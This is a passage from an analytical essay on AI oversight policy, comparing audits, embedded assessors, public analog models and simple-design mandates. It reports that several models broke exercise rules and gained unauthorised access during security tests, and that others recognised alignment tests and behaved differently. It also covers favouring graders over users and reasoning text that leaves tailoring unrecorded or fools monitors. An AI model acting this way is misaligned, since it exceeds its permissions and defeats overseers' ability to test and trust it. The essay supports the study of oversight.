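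The exercise is close to a targeted audit in the economists' sense, since it focuses on a known mismatch between what the developer wants and what the system does. But it came after the incident, which would be too late if the first incident were a catastrophe.

The targeted test also covers only cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. Mythos 5's 60 per cent rate comes from simulated exercises built to elicit misbehaviour, so it would be a very poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves for an ordinary customer.

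### When a model recognises the test

The low rates for Anthropic's later models could mean that the company fixed the fault, but those models are also much more likely to recognise that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, and identified the purpose of the test 45 per cent of the time when the investigators asked. Its successors did both much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

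GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32 per cent could overstate its misconduct outside the test. In 89 per cent of runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were involved. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. Mythos 5 had also described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway, so the investigators advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated.

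Recognition can change the case for a design rule. In the earlier example, audits cut a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe to 0.2 per cent, and a mandate that halved the rest was not worth its cost. Now suppose dangerous systems recognise a share r of the audits and behave well in those. The audits catch only

0.8 × (1 − r)

of the dangerous systems. If r is one half, the remaining risk is 0.6 per cent and the mandate is worthwhile. The two policies break even when r is one quarter. (The example assumed a cheap mandate, not one that removed most general-purpose AI.)

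Nobody knows the true value of r, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagree about whether staged temptations are meaningful evidence. More realistic tests would help, as would monitoring models during real work, where there is no test to recognise.

Training may also lead models to behave differently under assessment. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (July 2026), studied this effect in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted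 another, then measured whose preference it followed. Later versions favored the grader's preference more.

A model that optimizes for a grader's approval might do well in an audit, which resembles grading, and then serve its users less faithfully. The study doesn't establish that released models do this, since developers add safety training and o3 is now an old model. It does give auditors something specific to look for, because an experiment can put the grader's wishes in known conflict with the user's. Outsiders can't easily run such an experiment, because it requires training the model further and, ideally, having versions from earlier in its development.

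### Assessors inside the companies

Developers can search far more material than any outsider, but they can also miss things. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found these in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

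Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Only a developer could have run a search this large. But one Claude model might overlook the same things as another, and outsiders can't judge how likely that is without access of their own.

Several outside organisations now have such access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

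OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

An assessor who stays inside a company can follow unexpected leads, whereas an ordinary audit that uses tests written in advance covers only what the test writers thought of. The assessor may also see how a model behaves in everyday internal work, which matters because a short review before release can miss the worst behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but the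 most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that control should rely more on staged release and continued monitoring.

METR and the other assessors have less power than bank examiners. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. The assessors are there because the companies agreed to it, and they can only publish their findings. In Blattner and colleagues' model, the audit works because the regulator rejects any system with the wrong weights. An assessor's report restricts a developer only if a regulator, a customer or the developer itself acts on it. A law could require embedded assessors and let a regulator block a release based on their findings. OpenAI's agreed scopes also leave open what happens when the important evidence lies outside them.

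### A small model for public inspection

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for many more people to inspect frontier systems without being given the systems themselves. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to publish, within one to three months, a small "analog" with 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, then train it further to imitate the large model. Researchers anywhere could examine the analog's internal numbers, and the company could keep selling the large model unchanged.

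The proposal costs far less than a limit on complexity. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model.

That estimate looks too low for an analog that uses the same data. It allows 5,700 hours on one AI chip for the initial training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a good chip might perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the budget covers about 170 billion tokens. Geiping and colleagues trained a smaller research model on 800 billion, and frontier developers use many trillions. Using ten trillion tokens would raise the initial training cost from $70,000 to about $4 million, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

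It is harder to tell whether an analog would reveal much about the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite researchers who found an internal adjustment that suppressed a planted fault in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated it to models with 1.5 billion and three billion. In the larger models, the fault's trigger had worked nearly every time, but after the adjustment it worked less than 5 per cent of the time. Other researchers transferred adjustments from models with one or three billion parameters to one with eight billion.

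In those experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, it would be 20 to 200 times as large. Models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways, which is some evidence over a wider range of sizes, but models that represent words similarly may still have different aims.

The experiments also tested whether a remedy carries over, but the researchers already knew what the fault was. An auditor with no known disagreement to start from needs a fault in the large model to show up in the small one. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may emerge only at frontier scale. Mythos 5's misconduct came during a long and difficult task that a model a hundredth of its size might well be unable to attempt, so researchers could have studied such a model for months without seeing anything similar.

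## Whether simple designs can be checked in practice

The failings of audits support a mandate only if people can check the simple designs it would permit. Blattner and colleagues assume they can, because under their simple rule the regulator picks every weight in the formula. It is easy to confirm that a lender uses the approved weights, but to decide which weights to approve, someone must read the formula and see whom it will treat badly.

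Being able to check a design is worth more when the rule is looser. In the delegation example, suppose that reading a design lets the regulator remove all of the developer's misalignment b. With a ceiling of 0.3 and b at 0.4, this lowers the regulator's loss only from 0.123 to 0.114, because nearly all the loss comes from the designs that the ceiling forbids. With a ceiling of 0.7 and b at 0.3, it lowers the loss from 0.054 to 0.009, and removing just half of the misalignment lowers it to 0.0225. Checking is therefore worth most in fields like credit scoring, where readable models already do nearly everything the public needs.

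### People given a clear model

The best-known tests are four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either the whole formula or only its answer. The two models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behavior came from the presentation.

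In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow them more closely than other participants did, though they would have done better if they had, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The next apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if buyers don't want it, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected that price by less than people who could not.

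| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated each price before they met the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | about half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

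Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. People shown the clear eight-feature model, which displayed the most information, made the worst guesses about the model and the worst price estimates in the first two experiments, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

These participants were members of the public earning a dollar or two, and they were using a model rather than inspecting it. The researchers did something much closer to a regulator's job when they read the formula, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and invented an apartment that would expose the fault. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. The readable formula thus helped the researchers find a failure but hindered the participants working through cases. This supports inspecting models before release, but it gives little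 reason to expect a loan officer or a judge to catch a readable score's mistakes one file at a time, unless the software flags unusual cases or asks for their own estimate first.

A later study with a different design also found no general advantage for readable models. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The school staff used models that predicted which students would fail, and the property staff used models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Everyone tried one readable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one black box. People were not significantly better with either type at predicting the output or picking out the most important feature, and they found the readable models more confusing. Many of those who saw a decision tree named the feature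 at the top as the most important, even when another one mattered more.

The study is weaker evidence against readable models than its headline suggests. Each person did each task only once per model, and some misunderstood the second task. Everyone also received a ranking of the features by importance, so users of the black box already had much of the information a readable model is supposed to provide. Still, the result undercuts the idea that choosing a decision tree is enough to ensure that people can check the model.

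People can also read too much into an accurate explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) studies this problem with decision trees and logistic regression because explanations taken directly from such models are guaranteed to be faithful, so any misunderstanding must come from somewhere else. For example, a borrower who learns that her low income counted against her might conclude that her age did not, even though the explanation didn't mention age.

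### Predicting a system without understanding it

Some complex systems are easier to predict than some very simple ones. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, assigned 1,250 Americans to 25 methods of ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a ranked feed but not the rule behind it. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

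Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only with algorithms that met three conditions: the idea behind the algorithm had to come readily to mind, it had to be a single coherent idea, and the algorithm had to apply it much as a person would. People were right 85 per cent of the time with algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time with the others, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The amount of computation mattered little. People did well with a deep learning model that scores posts for severe toxicity, and badly with rules that only counted commas or first-person pronouns.

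A regulator would know the rule, and could easily predict the output of a published rule that counts commas, so this is a weak argument against simple designs. It better supports the claim that some complex designs are easier to understand than their size suggests.

But the same experiment shows that people can predict an algorithm well without understanding its rule. Among people assigned to the predictable algorithms, only 61 per cent described the rule more or less correctly. Many of those whose feed ranked posts by likes believed that views, replies or retweets were involved. Their predictions were still good because posts with many likes tend to have many views, replies and retweets too. An inspector with the wrong theory would likewise predict correctly until the signals stopped rising and falling together. If a system behaves differently only under a rare trigger, the inspector's predictions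 could fail in the one case that matters.

### From readable parts to a readable whole

The three-rule list that matched COMPAS is easy to check because it is short. Longer lists are harder because each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules missed. In a list of 1,000 rules, rule 900 might read "refuse anyone under 25", but to know whom it refuses, an inspector has to work through the 899 rules above it. An inspector who reads each rule correctly 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of reading all 1,000 correctly. The sparse-circuit researchers needed about a day for each circuit. At that pace, one person would need roughly four working years to study 1,000 parts, not including the time needed to study how the parts work together.

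A computer can do some of this work exactly. It can list every group of people that a decision tree treats alike and check whether the tree's treatment of any group breaks a stated rule, which is an advantage over a large neural network. The regulator must still think of the right rule to check, and it again relies on a tool, though one more dependable than most explainers.

With additive models, the type that did so well in the heart study, the same data can support more than one set of curves, and checking against the data cannot show which set is right. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several kinds of this problem, known as non-identifiability, and therefore urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

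Suppose every applicant's credit card limit is exactly a fifth of their income. One lender scores applicants only on income, giving 2 points per $1,000, and another scores them only on card limit, giving 10 points per $1,000. Every applicant gets the same score from both lenders. A regulator that objected to the use of income would reject the first formula and approve the second, but switching formulas wouldn't change any applicant's score.

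Real variables are never related so exactly, and the two formulas would give different results for people with a high income and a low limit. Those people may be rare in the data, which makes it hard to tell from past cases which formula works better for them. An inspector can still calculate what an additive model will do with any given applicant, but cannot safely conclude from a flat income curve that income plays no part.

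Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research on neural networks. A small model carries the same risk if a regulator stops testing it because it is easy to read.

### Written reasoning that people can read but not rely on

The milder rule, which would require models to reason in text, also assumes that someone can check the result. Two studies from the second half of 2026 distinguish the ways this assumption can fail.

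Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a clue to the user's leanings, either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, as it would if the model had looked it up. The researchers checked whether the answer matched the user's leanings and whether the written reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

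The rate of unrecorded tailoring is

share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

Across the 15 models, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the clue, depending on how it arrived. If half the answers follow it and the reasoning records the decision in 60 per cent of those, a fifth of all answers are tailored to the user's preference with no record. Every model's reasoning recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool or when the model had to infer the preference. Unrecorded tailoring was between 3 and 21 percentage points more common with clues from tools. The exact rates depend on which language model does the grading, but the main findings held with a second grading model.

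Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning helps a monitor that already sees the question and the answer. The better of their two monitors ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The reasoning contributed only one or two percentage points of that when the clue came from the user, and nothing detectable when the clue came from a tool. The weaker monitor gained two to three points from the reasoning in every case.

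Instructing the models to attribute every relevant fact to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and users on seven models and widened it on four. In four of the seven, the narrowing was hardly an improvement, because it happened mainly as unrecorded tailoring became more common where it had been rarer.

This matters for systems that act on someone's behalf, since they get most of their information through tools. But taking a user's side on a political question requires little reasoning, so the experiment doesn't refute the argument that a system can't work out a long and dangerous plan without writing it out.

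Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a different weakness, in the reader of the reasoning. Three open-weight models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses of 59 tasks. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, which should have made judging easier.

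The jury rated each analysis "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". For the smallest model's analyses, it agreed with human reviewers 42 per cent of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched the reviewers 53 per cent of the time. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under a stricter marking scheme, it rejected nearly everything.

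In one case, a model produced a fluent argument that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted it unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text and those that copy it all stop at the same null character.

There was some evidence that the written analysis was connected to the computation behind it. Suppressing an internal signal linked to spotting a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for signals chosen at random. The jury's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the text was honest. People did better than the jury, but far from perfectly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human reviewers scored 0.56 with each other, and the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15. Newer models might make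 better jurors. Still, a regulator that receives millions of pages of reasoning will have to rely on automated readers, and a rule that secures the text does not ensure that those readers are competent.

### Moving the complexity elsewhere

Developers who profit from complexity will look for ways to move it to parts of the system the rule does not cover, most easily the inputs. If a rule limits a lender to a formula with one variable, the lender can train a neural network on everything in the credit file, call the output a "repayment index", and use that index as the variable. The formula then has a single weight, equal to 1. A regulator that approves it has read the whole formula but has no control over the neural network that determines the result.

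Lenders would not even have to build the network, because a commercial credit score is already a single number produced by a great deal of calculation. Popowski and colleagues note more generally that a linear model can be more opaque than a deep neural network if its features are convoluted enough.

A rule could require every input to be a recorded fact, such as an income or a missed payment. This would keep hard-to-check inputs out of simple models, but it would also ban credit scores, machine readings of X-rays and any other usable number derived from messy data.

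Developers can also add complexity by using more models. A lender limited to five variables could fit a separate formula in each of 500 districts. Each formula would pass inspection on its own, but together they would have 2,500 weights, and whatever the regulator wanted to prevent could lie in the differences between districts. Or the lender could use one formula and refit it every night. If each version took a day to review, checking them all would take one inspector every day of the year.

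Some decisions are made before the formula runs. If a lender uses a complex model to choose who sees a loan advertisement, it can then use a simple formula to assess every applicant fairly, because the people it wanted to avoid never saw the advertisement and didn't apply.

A rule that covered the whole path from raw records to final outcome would catch all of these tricks. To enforce it, though, the regulator would have to trace that path, work out what each stage does and test the result. That is much closer to auditing a complex system than to reading a formula, so much of the inspection work the mandate was supposed to avoid would remain.

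A cap on opaque serial depth, which limits hidden reasoning, counts the model's text as readable, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its words meanings that people cannot decode. They think this is unlikely by default. Their more practical worry is that a developer that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable may get reasoning that looks acceptable but reflects the computation less well. They decline to recommend that companies show the chain of thought to users, because legal and reputational risks would then push developers to clean it up. A law that punished companies for what their models wrote would create the same pressure, and a developer that cleaned up the text would be complying with the letter of the law.

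### What present law asks

Current law mostly demands an explanation and leaves the choice of design to the developer.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about design. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that their operation is transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. But the article does not specify which types of model are allowed or limit their complexity, so a provider can try to satisfy it with a neural network, good documentation and a tool that helps users interpret the results.

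In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, give people who are refused credit a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. This restricts design only indirectly. Under these rules, a lender can use a model of any complexity as long as it can work out the true reasons for a refusal.

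Canada is adding a requirement that banks and insurers prove to regulators, rather than customers, how their AI makes decisions. In July 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported that they had less than a year to comply. The requirement comes from the banking supervisor's guideline on model risk, which covers how institutions document, test and manage their models but does not limit them to simple ones.

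| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Does it limit complexity directly? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | the organisation that uses the system | no |
| US credit-denial rules | the person refused credit | no |
| Canadian model-risk guideline | the supervisor | no |

None of these comes close to a full-transparency mandate, so none can show what such a mandate would achieve. But the difficulties of reading a simple model apply to them too. Under the American rule, the lender that scores income would tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low, and the lender that scores card limits would tell her that her limit was too low. Both explanations would be true of each lender's own formula, even though the two lenders would reject exactly the same people.
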